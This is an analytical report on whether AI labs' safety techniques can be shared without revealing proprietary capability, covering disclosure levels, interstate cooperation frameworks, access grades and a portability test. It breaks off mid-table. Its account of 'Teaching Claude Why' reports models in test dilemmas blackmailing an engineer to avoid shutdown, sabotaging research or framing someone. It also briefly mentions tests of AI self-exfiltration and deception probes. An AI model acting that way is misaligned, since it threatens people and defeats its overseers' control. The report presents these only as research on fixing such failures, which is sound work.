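# Criteria for judging how separable an AI safety technique is from proprietary capability

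## What it means for a safety technique to be separable

An AI safety technique is separable to the degree that the company that developed it can disclose it, and others can use it, without needing or revealing the company's private assets. A safety technique is any method meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. It may be a way of training the model, a safeguard around it, a tool for inspecting its inner workings or a test. Much of this work happens inside competing frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A method that makes one lab's models safer could often do the same for another's, but some methods are so closely tied to how a lab builds its products that explaining them would reveal how those products are built.

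The term has no settled meaning in the AI literature. The definition above is a working one, as are the two halves and the five disclosure levels below.

### How labs make a frontier model, and what they keep secret

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the stage that takes the most data and computing power, they train the model on this material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In post-training, they shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat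 interface and web access, release the result, and continue to monitor and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers can apply safety techniques at each of these stages. They can remove dangerous knowledge from the data before pretraining, use post-training to make a model refuse certain requests, add a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, and watch for misuse after release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a current example of a late-stage safeguard. The two products are the same model, but Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and block the risky ones.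 They also block some harmless requests, which the company accepted in exchange for a wider safety margin. Such safeguards run outside the model, so a lab could in principle share one without sharing the model.

Labs would rather not share several things besides model weights. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, identifies information that a company could release before a training run but may regard as commercially sensitive: the start and end dates, the amount of computing power, the datasets, the model's expected capability, and details of the computing cluster. Most of these would give competitors some insight into release dates, performance or costs. Datasets are a special case because a company gains from good data that its competitors lack "or do not even know about". Belfield also reports an allegation that openness about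 data could expose scraped copyrighted material and so provide evidence for lawsuits.

Some developers release a model's weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify this open-weight model. Others keep the weights closed and sell access to the model through an interface.

### Portability and exposure

The separability of a safety technique depends on its portability and its exposure. Portability is whether the technique still works outside the lab that made it. Exposure is what sharing the technique reveals about how the lab builds its models. A fully separable technique has high portability and low exposure, but a technique can have one without the other.

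A filter that removes text about enhancing pathogens from training data is portable, because another developer could run it on a different collection of documents and get much the same benefit. But a complete account of the filter would include the sources it handles, the settings for each, and how much text it removed from each. A competitor who read that account would learn what the lab trains on and roughly in what proportions. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why labs leave safety work unpublished, recounts an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) that found a similar concern behind the self-driving car industry's reluctance to share crash data. Some interviewees feared that the data would reveal details of their machine-learning systems, because the way a company collects, stores and labels its data hints at how it uses the data.

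The opposite case is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect something such as signs of deception. A trained probe is a list of numbers that fits one layer of one model. If a lab published that list, rivals would learn little from it beyond the width of the layer. They also could not use it, because the same numbers would not work in a different network.

When a lab declines to share a technique because it is "too specific to our systems", the lab may mean that the technique would work poorly on other systems (poor portability) or that sharing it would reveal proprietary details (high exposure). Poor portability calls for more work on the technique, such as trying it on open-weight models. If the problem is high exposure, the lab has to limit what it discloses by finding a version that leaves out the revealing details.

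### Five levels of disclosure

A lab can usually choose among several levels of disclosure, from secrecy to full publication. The table shows what the lab would disclose at each level for a hypothetical classifier that blocks questions about weapons.

| Disclosure level | What the lab releases | For the weapons classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The finding | That something works, or how well | "A classifier in front of our model stops most such questions and few harmless ones" |
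| 2. The method in outline | The idea and its main steps | Train a small model on examples of forbidden and permitted questions, and let it screen requests |
| 3. The full recipe | Every setting and choice that a skilled team would need to repeat the work | The categories, the instructions for generating examples, the mix of examples, the thresholds |
| 4. The code and data | The working materials | The training program and the examples themselves |
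| 5. The trained weights | The finished component | The classifier, ready to run |

The outline of this classifier reveals only what a competent engineer would guess, yet it is still useful to a developer who has no such safeguard. The recipe would also show how the lab gets its own models to write and grade training examples, a procedure the lab may well use to improve its products. The technique is separable at level 2 and much less so at level 3, so calling it "separable" or "inseparable" is incomplete without naming the level.

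If each level includes the ones before it, usefulness to outsiders and exposure can only grow from one level to the next. What matters is whether outsiders can make the technique work before the lab reaches the level at which it gives away something it needs to keep. For the probe, the outline is enough for other developers to train their own, and the published numbers would add almost nothing for them. An outline may be almost useless for a method that depends on hundreds of small choices. Even a full recipe may not be enough if the method relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

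The order of the levels is a convention, and a real disclosure may skip a level. For example, developers of open-weight models often release the weights (level 5) but keep the training data (level 4) private.

Safety work can be shareable at one level of detail but not at another. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, recently examined internal evidence at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This was an assessment rather than a safety technique, but it raised the same disclosure problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR added that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they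 covered.

When disclosure stops at level 1, readers have to take the finding on trust. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee that had asked about the redactions that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White conceded that its absence made METR's work hard for others to verify.

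The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material but asked for the full text in confidence. Who receives information is therefore a separate question from how much of it a lab releases. Belfield draws the same distinction and proposes that companies give governments or other trusted bodies what they cannot safely publish. A technique that is inseparable for the purpose of publication may still be fit to show to an auditor. This section uses "separability" for the harder case, in which rivals can read whatever the lab discloses.

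### Safety or capability, danger, and willingness

A technique's separability depends on what it needs and what sharing it would reveal, not on whether it counts as safety or capability work. Nobody outside the lab can use the trained probe, though it is purely a safety tool and people often expect safety work to be easy to share. A method that mostly makes models more capable may need no private assets, so an outsider could apply it from the published description. The labels are also hard to assign; *On closed-door AI safety research* gives reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards answers people prefer, as an example of work that fits neither label well.

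Companies may keep information secret to protect the public as well as for commercial reasons, and the two reasons are separate in their own promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to be open about how they handle risk, but Belfield notes two exceptions. One covers hazardous information, whose disclosure would "increase risk", and the other covers proprietary information, whose disclosure would "divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society.

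White's letter, dated 4 December 2026, is about proprietary information. The next day, the same company disclosed a case involving hazardous information. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two firms, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. This was a level 1 disclosure with little detail. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected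 standards or said whether the flaws only weaken them or break them, and that the missing information had led to alarmed speculation.

The statement doesn't explicitly say why the methods were withheld, so the motive has to be inferred. Most of the evidence suggests they were withheld because they are dangerous. The weaknesses affect cryptography now in use, and both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on it. Anthropic's earlier conduct also supports this explanation. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production. The company also released a paper on theoretical weaknesses in two algorithms meant for the next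 generation of encryption. Johnson reported that these weaknesses were not serious enough to stop the algorithms' adoption. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to hide how its models find such flaws, it would have had much the same reason to withhold those findings.

The dates of discovery fit this reading less well, and the motive may be partly commercial. The dates would show competitors when an unreleased model had reached a certain level of ability, which is close to what Belfield lists as commercially sensitive. The dates might also help a hostile state work out how soon it could do the same.

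One way to separate the two kinds of secret is to ask whether the objection to publishing would remain if every rival lab already had the information. White's stated objection would disappear, because Anthropic made its redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. The objection to publishing the cryptographic attacks would remain. Two competitors had each made such discoveries, and both still kept them from everyone else. A trade secret also loses its value when competitors catch up, whereas an attack on old cryptography loses most of its danger once the world has moved to new standards (Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027).

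A technique can therefore be highly separable and still be a bad candidate for publication. An attack that gets past the safeguards of many models may need nothing private and reveal nothing about how any lab trains its models. *On closed-door AI safety research* nonetheless says labs should withhold successful attacks on sufficiently capable public models. The weapons classifier has a similar problem at level 5, because an attacker with the finished component could privately test ways to evade it.

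The remaining factor is willingness, since a lab may withhold a technique that it could share without revealing its secrets. The same essay suggests possible motives: a wish to be known as the only safe lab, a head start if regulation tightens, or reluctance to publicise a safeguard that the lab finds too expensive to use itself. Its author thinks more mundane reasons, chiefly the time it takes to write up research, probably account for most unpublished safety work. The author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, so these explanations are best read as hypotheses. A lab may also publish something revealing because it thinks the benefit is worth the loss. Whether a lab publishes a technique is therefore only weak evidence of whether the technique is separable, especially as labs' internal publication rules also affect the outcome.

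### The criteria

Portability and exposure are too broad to judge directly, so the assessment of a real technique has to go through narrower questions:

- Dependence on frontier weights is the extent to which the technique works only for someone who has the weights of a frontier model.
- Dependence on scale is the extent to which it works only on very large models or with very large amounts of computing power.
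- Dependence on proprietary data is the extent to which it needs data that the lab alone holds.
- Dependence on infrastructure is the extent to which it needs the lab's internal software, hardware or monitoring systems.
- Capability spillover is any gain in a model's general ability that comes with the technique.
- Product-quality spillover is any gain or loss in what customers value, such as helpfulness, reliability, speed or price.
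- Rival uplift is the competitive benefit that another developer gets from the disclosed technique, relative to the lab that disclosed it.

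## Earlier frameworks for deciding which safety work can be shared

Most researchers who have studied which safety work is safe to share have asked whether rival governments, especially those of the United States and China, could cooperate on AI safety without making each other's AI more powerful. These researchers discuss capability spillover and rival uplift under other names, but they hardly discuss portability.

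### Four risks of cooperating with a rival state

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, come closest to a test of separability. They describe four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on technical AI safety:

- Cooperation could advance the global frontier of AI capability. This happens if a safer system is also a more capable one, or if the results make systems more suitable for deployment. A state that wanted such gains for itself would lose by sharing them.
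- It could differentially advance the rival, so that the rival gains on the state that shares. This matters most to a state that is ahead, or thinks it is.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. To estimate how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that the two sides build together.

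They then judged four areas of research against these risks. They chose areas where cooperation was already emerging or had prominent advocates.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
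| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification and protocols are rated as easier to share because the parties can mostly limit the work to what they all already know. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a training run used. Checking whether a model was trained on a particular dataset counts as verification, but finding out what data it was trained on does not. The check can stay within limits that both sides set beforehand. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

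Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a state that helps design a checking mechanism might include a way to fake compliance. The proposed remedy for fake compliance is to develop the mechanism openly and pay outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Writing them mostly means agreeing on existing knowledge, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models. The remaining danger is that states or companies will use standard-setting to favour themselves, as both have done before.

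Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, are harder to share because a good test of a dangerous ability includes ways of drawing out the model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. Developers later built it into some reasoning models. Tests for weapons-related abilities also draw on specialist knowledge that a state may not want to pass on. Infrastructure, such as shared computing clusters and research software, is risky to share because people can use it for almost anything.

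The gap between the easier and harder areas is small. Evaluations rate half a step worse than verification on three of the four risks and the same on the other, and no area rates above "moderate" on any risk. The paper says that states need not avoid the harder two areas.

The choice of areas limits the framework more than the ratings do, because none of the four areas is a way of training a safer model. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique that also improves performance, but they do not rate it or any other training method. Training methods are the safety techniques that a lab would find hardest to explain without describing how it builds its products.

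### How safety work can help a rival

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three ways safety technology can improve capability. Some techniques directly serve both purposes. For example, training on human feedback can make a model follow whatever values its developer prefers. Others can be repurposed, as when a developer uses a test of a model's hacking ability to train that ability. Finally, safety research can produce an insight that someone else turns into a capability advance. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers because they have limited access to advanced chips.

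RAND also describes an indirect effect. Just as better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage people to drive faster, a country with more controllable AI may put it into military or other critical systems sooner. The net risk could then rise even if the shared technique works as intended and leaks nothing.

RAND grants that there is truth in the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how long rediscovery takes, which the commentary doesn't estimate for any technique.

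RAND concludes that it is safer to discuss nontechnical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. It cites as a precedent the American decision to share permissive action links, which guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Governments have since moved roughly in the direction RAND favoured. In September 2026, the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. This is only weak evidence for RAND's argument, because an alert system would also appeal to governments that had never thought about leaking technology.

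Avoiding all technical subjects is a blunt rule. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, had already tried to sort individual techniques. They wanted to find subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss in unofficial talks without spreading dangerous capabilities or revealing how advanced either country's AI was. They put three kinds of technical safety work in the lower-risk group:

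- multi-agent safety, which aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact with each other
- power aversion, which aims to stop AI systems from seeking excessive influence
- anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour.

Details of how to improve human feedback in training went into the higher-risk group, because they make models both safer and more capable.

Guest and Williams also divide evaluations into two kinds. Tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to build bioweapons, are risky to share because they show how to bring those abilities out. Tests for evasive abilities, such as whether an AI can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, are less risky because a rival would struggle to turn an AI's escape from human oversight into a weapon. But they concede that methods for testing whether an AI can act independently might help people build better AI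 agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

That concession has become more important, and the low 2024 rating for the commercial sensitivity of multi-agent safety may also be out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp increase in the use of agents during 2025 and names worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to further adoption. Customers would now pay for a method that stops groups of agents from failing.

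Guest and Williams noticed another problem that affects even the lowest disclosure level. If a developer reveals that it has started testing for a particular dangerous ability, others may infer that its models are close to having it, even if the developer doesn't explain its methods. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials see this kind of disclosure as an advantage of safety talks, which they think would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

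### Clear cases and a grey area

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The British and American institutes have seen more confidential company information than most, because the leading labs are in their countries. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for them to decide what to pass on to an international network of such institutes. Under this proposal, if a piece of information would be useful to share, the institute should check whether it could include proprietary information and whether a leak could advance capability research or increase national security risks.

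If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information by default. Thurnherr calls these cases "No Brainers", and they include standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, and software for running tests. If the answer to either question is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institute should keep it from the network for now but might give it to a trusted ally. Examples are model weights, proprietary datasets and reports of cyberattacks on labs. Everything else falls into a "Gray Area", including preliminary research, forecasts of future capabilities and detailed evaluation methods, and the institute decides case by case.

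This scheme is useful for judging separability because it accounts for both level of detail and timing. A general standard for evaluations is a clear case, while the full method is not. Results from tests done before a model's release are high-trust information until the release and fall into the grey area afterwards. A lab's own secrets also become less sensitive over time.

Thurnherr is also unusual in making proprietary content a separate criterion. The reason is the institute's interest rather than the company's, since companies may stop cooperating with an institute that spreads their secrets too widely. That risk does not show how much the company would lose.

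### Collaboration between labs

A draft report from early 2024 examines how firms in aviation, energy, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity collaborate on safety, then rates nine practices that AI labs might work on together. The ratings cover how easy it would be to collaborate, how much safety would improve, and how much could go wrong. The author calls the ratings subjective and gives brief reasons for them, but no scoring procedure.

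The summary lists alignment techniques, model evaluations and cybersecurity as the practices with higher collaboration risk. The author thinks alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend, are hard to separate from later gains in capability and may give their discoverer a significant advantage. Sharing evaluations could alert other labs to abilities that are dangerous but commercially useful. Cybersecurity involves sensitive information about a lab's defences. In the security industry, the author notes, firms often publish general advice but keep the details for direct exchanges or exclusive groups. Lower-risk practices include risk assessments, outside audits and background checks.

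The ratings do not entirely match this summary. In the detailed list, information security has a low potential downside and incident reporting a high one, while the summary treats incident reporting as low-risk and cybersecurity as higher-risk. Only alignment techniques and evaluations are listed as risky in both. The draft is therefore decent evidence that someone who thought specifically about labs worried about those two areas, but weak evidence about the rest.

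### From states to companies

The table compares the five frameworks.

| Framework | Who shares with whom | What it sorts | Criteria it uses | Criteria it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and colleagues | Rival states | Four research areas | Capability spillover, rival uplift, exposure of other strategic technology, openings for harm | Product quality, portability |
| Guest and Williams | American and Chinese experts | Topics and some single techniques | Spread of capabilities, disclosure of how advanced a country's AI is | Market effects, sabotage, portability |
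| RAND | The United States with China | Technical and nontechnical subjects | Three kinds of capability spillover, riskier use, length of a technical lead | Company secrets, product quality, portability |
| Thurnherr | Two safety institutes with a network | Kinds of information | Proprietary content, harm from a leak, benefits of sharing | Product quality, sabotage, portability |
| The 2024 draft | Frontier labs | Nine practices | Capability spillover, alerts to rivals, sensitive information, legal risk, ease, safety benefit | Product quality, portability |

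None of these frameworks uses portability as a criterion, so they have no counterpart to the questions about dependence on frontier weights, scale, data and infrastructure. This makes sense for a state that worries about leaks, since it loses little if a rival cannot use what it receives. But a lab that wants other developers' models to be safer has to consider whether those developers could make the technique work.

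Bengio and colleagues apply the approach of Bucknall and colleagues to companies as well as countries. They argue that competitors share an interest in some safety work, much as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety. Their examples are verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, although Bucknall and colleagues had rated evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation. They limit the claim to work "outside areas of sensitive intellectual property", but it is hard for a lab to know where those areas begin.

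The four risks apply differently to companies than to states. A state compares itself with a rival on strategic capability, but a company can lose market share over much smaller differences. Suppose a lab finds a way to make its model refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more dangerous ones. The method has little military value, so a government might accept its publication, but the lab might prefer to keep it private because customers notice needless refusals. Product quality therefore needs its own criterion.

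The third risk needs the most rewriting to apply to companies. Bucknall and colleagues define it as exposing strategic technology other than AI, such as details of national infrastructure, but a company mainly worries about exposing its AI secrets, including its training methods and data.

Sabotage matters less because rival labs can usually take each other to court, and a lab caught planting a backdoor would lose customers. Most of the danger also comes from joint work, and publishing a description of a method gives nobody access to the lab's systems. If the lab releases code or trained weights, the recipient still faces some risk because these could contain a hidden flaw.

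Staff movement favors sharing, unlike market share. Researchers can change employers more easily than they can move between rival states, and they take their knowledge with them. If a secret is likely to leave with an employee within a year, the lab gives up less by publishing it now. Companies also face legal problems that states do not. The 2024 draft warns that close cooperation could breach competition law, or make several firms liable for harm caused by a practice they developed together.

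The concerns about states also apply when a lab shares its work, because researchers in a rival country can read any method the lab publishes openly. A lab can avoid this only by sharing with a narrower audience.

### Ratings of whole areas

The main weakness of these frameworks is that they mostly rate broad categories by expert judgement, although techniques within one category can differ widely. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge these differences. A test of a model's ability to attack computer networks might reveal sensitive information, while a test of whether it produces biased content need not, yet both come under "evaluations" and share one set of ratings.

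Infrastructure has the worst ratings in the framework for rival states, yet Thurnherr, who co-wrote it, puts evaluation infrastructure among the clear cases for sharing. The two judgements are compatible because they cover different things. Thurnherr means software such as Inspect, the British institute's openly available testing platform, and Bucknall and colleagues agree that such tools probably expose nothing sensitive. Their broader category also includes shared computing clusters, which a rival could use to train dangerous models. Its ratings would therefore mislead someone deciding whether to release a testing tool.

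None of the frameworks reports independent ratings of the same item by several people, or a comparison of any rating with what happened after the work was shared. Their broad agreement is also less reassuring than it looks, because the groups that wrote them overlap. Thurnherr wrote the paper on rival states with others, including two researchers from RAND and one from the institute that published Guest and Williams's brief.

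The papers acknowledge many of these limits. Thurnherr says that future work can and should split the categories more finely, and that the framework will need frequent revision as institutions change. Guest and Williams leave open how to weigh the risk of leaks against the benefits of talking. Bucknall and colleagues say that their lists of four areas and four risks are not comprehensive, and that they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area. A "minimal" rating therefore means that sharing would probably do little damage, but a developer who received the work might still gain nothing from it.

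## Dependence on frontier weights and on scale

A safety technique can be hard to use outside the lab that made it because it depends on frontier weights or on scale. These are separate problems, though people often conflate them.

A tool for reading a model's internal activity needs weights, but those of a small open-weight model may be enough, and outsiders can develop the tool on one that runs on a laptop. A prompt that asks a model to check its own answer for harm needs no weights, but it may achieve nothing on a model too weak to recognise the harm. Outsiders therefore need a strong model to test the prompt properly, though paid API access is enough.

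Separability also depends on who the outsider is. A rival frontier lab has its own frontier weights, while a university group has only open-weight models and whatever the labs sell through an API. A technique's need for a frontier model therefore limits who can check and improve it more than which large developers can adopt it. If the technique needs one particular lab's weights, as a trained probe does, nobody outside that lab can check, improve or adopt it.

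### Grades of access

Researchers can have more or less access to a model without holding all of its weights. The five grades below are a working scale.

| Grade of access | What a researcher can do | A safety technique that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text in and out | Send prompts and read the replies | A filter on requests and answers, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers |
| 2. Output probabilities | See the probability that the model gives to each possible next word | A check on how confident the model is in an answer |
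| 3. Internal activations | Read, and sometimes change, the numbers inside the network as it runs | A probe for deception |
| 4. Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Training a model to resist manipulation |
| 5. Checkpoints | Compare copies of the model saved at several stages of training | Tracing when a bad behaviour appeared |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the first four grades. Checkpoints are rarer, because most developers release only the finished model and perhaps the base model, the version after pretraining and before post-training. Companies that sell closed models sometimes offer restricted fine-tuning without showing activations, so having a later grade does not always mean having the earlier ones.

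In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents searched for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for humans supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The agents came up with methods that need several grades at once. One method uses the strong model's output probabilities to estimate which of the weak model's labels are wrong. Another keeps the training examples whose labels fit patterns in the strong model's activations. Both then fine-tune the strong model, which requires grade 4. But the agents found these methods on models that anyone can download, with at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

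A technique's development and its use can need different grades. For example, a lab might fine-tune hundreds of models to learn which written instructions make an assistant safer, but anyone could then paste the best instructions into a prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity, called its activations, into readable features. Researchers need access to activations to develop one, but they don't need a frontier model.

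As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, the activations. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers in the layer. Researchers untangle them as follows:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each record is a vector x of, say, 4,000 numbers.
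2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of features, perhaps 64,000, by computing f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets most features stay off.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features: x̂ = W₂f + b₂.
4. The researchers train both parts to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises active features, so the network learns to describe each activation with only a few of them. The constant λ sets the balance. The columns of W₂ have a fixed length, since the network could otherwise shrink every feature and enlarge W₂ to compensate.
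5. The researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "threats" or "errors in computer code".
6. They turn the feature up or down inside the model and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

None of these steps needs anything from a frontier lab if the model is open-weight. In 2024, Google DeepMind made such work easier by releasing Gemma Scope, a collection of trained sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Someone who uses Gemma to find a better penalty for step 4 can publish it, and a lab can try it on a closed model the same day.

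An autoencoder's trained features, like a trained probe, do not transfer to another system, so a lab has to train a new autoencoder for its own, which costs more the larger the system is. Researchers also can't find the features behind long-term scheming in a small model that is incapable of it, and may discover too late that their tool misses those features in a larger one.

### A test of portability

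Outsiders with enough access can test whether a technique works for them. They apply it to open-weight models of several sizes, measure the share of the safety problem that it removes, and compare this with the lab's result on its own model:

share removed = (failure rate before − failure rate after) ÷ failure rate before

The measure is a simple case of one in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), which divides a model's improvement by the gap between its original score and a perfect one. Their method does not include the comparison with the lab's own figure. Comparing shares is fairer because models start with different failure rates. A fall from 40% to 20% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 10% to 2%, but it removes only half of the failures, compared with 80%.

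The testers should fix the recipe in advance and spend the same effort tuning it at each model size. The models should come from one family, since models from different developers also differ in data and design. The test scenarios should differ from the training examples, or a method that only teaches the model to pass the test will look portable.

Suppose a lab reports that a training method cut its frontier model's rate of deceptive answers from 20% to 4%, an 80% reduction. Outsiders then try the method on three open-weight models. The table gives three possible outcomes, all with invented numbers.

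| Model size (parameters) | Failure rate before | After, if the effect is steady | After, if it rises with size | After, if it falls with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 40% | 16% (60% removed) | 24% (40% removed) | 8% (80% removed) |
| 15 billion | 30% | 12% (60% removed) | 12% (60% removed) | 12% (60% removed) |
| 75 billion | 20% | 8% (60% removed) | 4% (80% removed) | 12% (40% removed) |

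In every case, the average share removed is 60%, or three-quarters of the lab's result, so someone who looked only at the average would call the method mostly portable.

That verdict is fair if the effect is steady across model sizes. In that case, larger models do not close the gap with the lab, so the missing quarter probably comes from something else, such as better training data. If the effect rises with size, the method depends on scale. A company with a 75-billion-parameter model can then expect the full benefit, but a company that makes a small phone assistant can't.

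If the effect shrinks as models get larger, the average overstates how well the method works on larger models. The method looks excellent on the smallest model, but we have little reason to expect it to help on a model much larger than 75 billion parameters. The lab's 80% then needs an explanation. The lab may have left an ingredient out of its description, or its test may have covered a narrower problem.

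Small tests can produce such trends by chance. If the testers used 200 scenarios, sampling error alone means the true rate behind the final 12% could be anywhere from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The share removed could then be anywhere from 17% to 63%, even if the starting rate were exact.

### Training methods that outsiders can try

The numbers needed for the test are seldom all available for real techniques. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures from inside a lab. The researchers wanted to fix a failure that Anthropic had found in models from across the industry. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

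Most of the experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned about the test from its pretraining data. The main measure was the average rate of bad behaviour across three kinds of scenario, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

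The team first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar temptations and resisted them, but the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and deleted the instructions before training. With the best instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data, to 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

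In the most efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI itself faces no such temptations. Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" matched the result of the 85 million. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on temptations, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

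Claude wrote the advice data in several steps, guided by Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that rewrite, the rate rose to 19%, almost as bad as the rate with no special training.

Other developers can try most of this. They need to fine-tune a model (grade 4), but the training set is small, at 3 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues also published the steps for generating the data and the wording of the extra instructions, so their disclosure is between an outline and a full recipe. But the final rewrite depends on a model that can apply a long ethical document to a hard case. A developer whose model does this badly may get far less from the method, even though nothing in the description is secret.

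Another of their methods requires an earlier checkpoint. The team trained a base model on invented documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well before teaching it to converse. The best version cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Outsiders can try this on any base model with openly released weights. In a separate experiment on a Haiku-sized model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to discourage harmful behaviour.

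Kutasov and colleagues report that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods change with scale, and they warn that other organisations may find that undocumented details matter. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. These improvements are encouraging, but the company changed much else in its training over the same period, so they do not show how much the methods contribute at larger sizes.

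Open character training has the opposite gap: there are results from outside the labs, but no lab figure to compare them with. Character training shapes an assistant's personality and apparent values. The labs use it but have not disclosed the full details, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version in *Open Character Training*. They applied it to three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic and deliberately malicious ones.

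The researchers first write about ten first-person statements describing the persona. A stronger open-weight model then answers questions in that persona, and the researchers train the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. Finally, the smaller model generates 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on these.

To see whether the persona lasted, Maiya and colleagues started each conversation with a reply from the original model and asked the trained model to continue. A classifier then judged whether the continuation was in character. Its score, out of a maximum of 1, shows how much the final stage helped:

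| Model | Without the final stage | Full method | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
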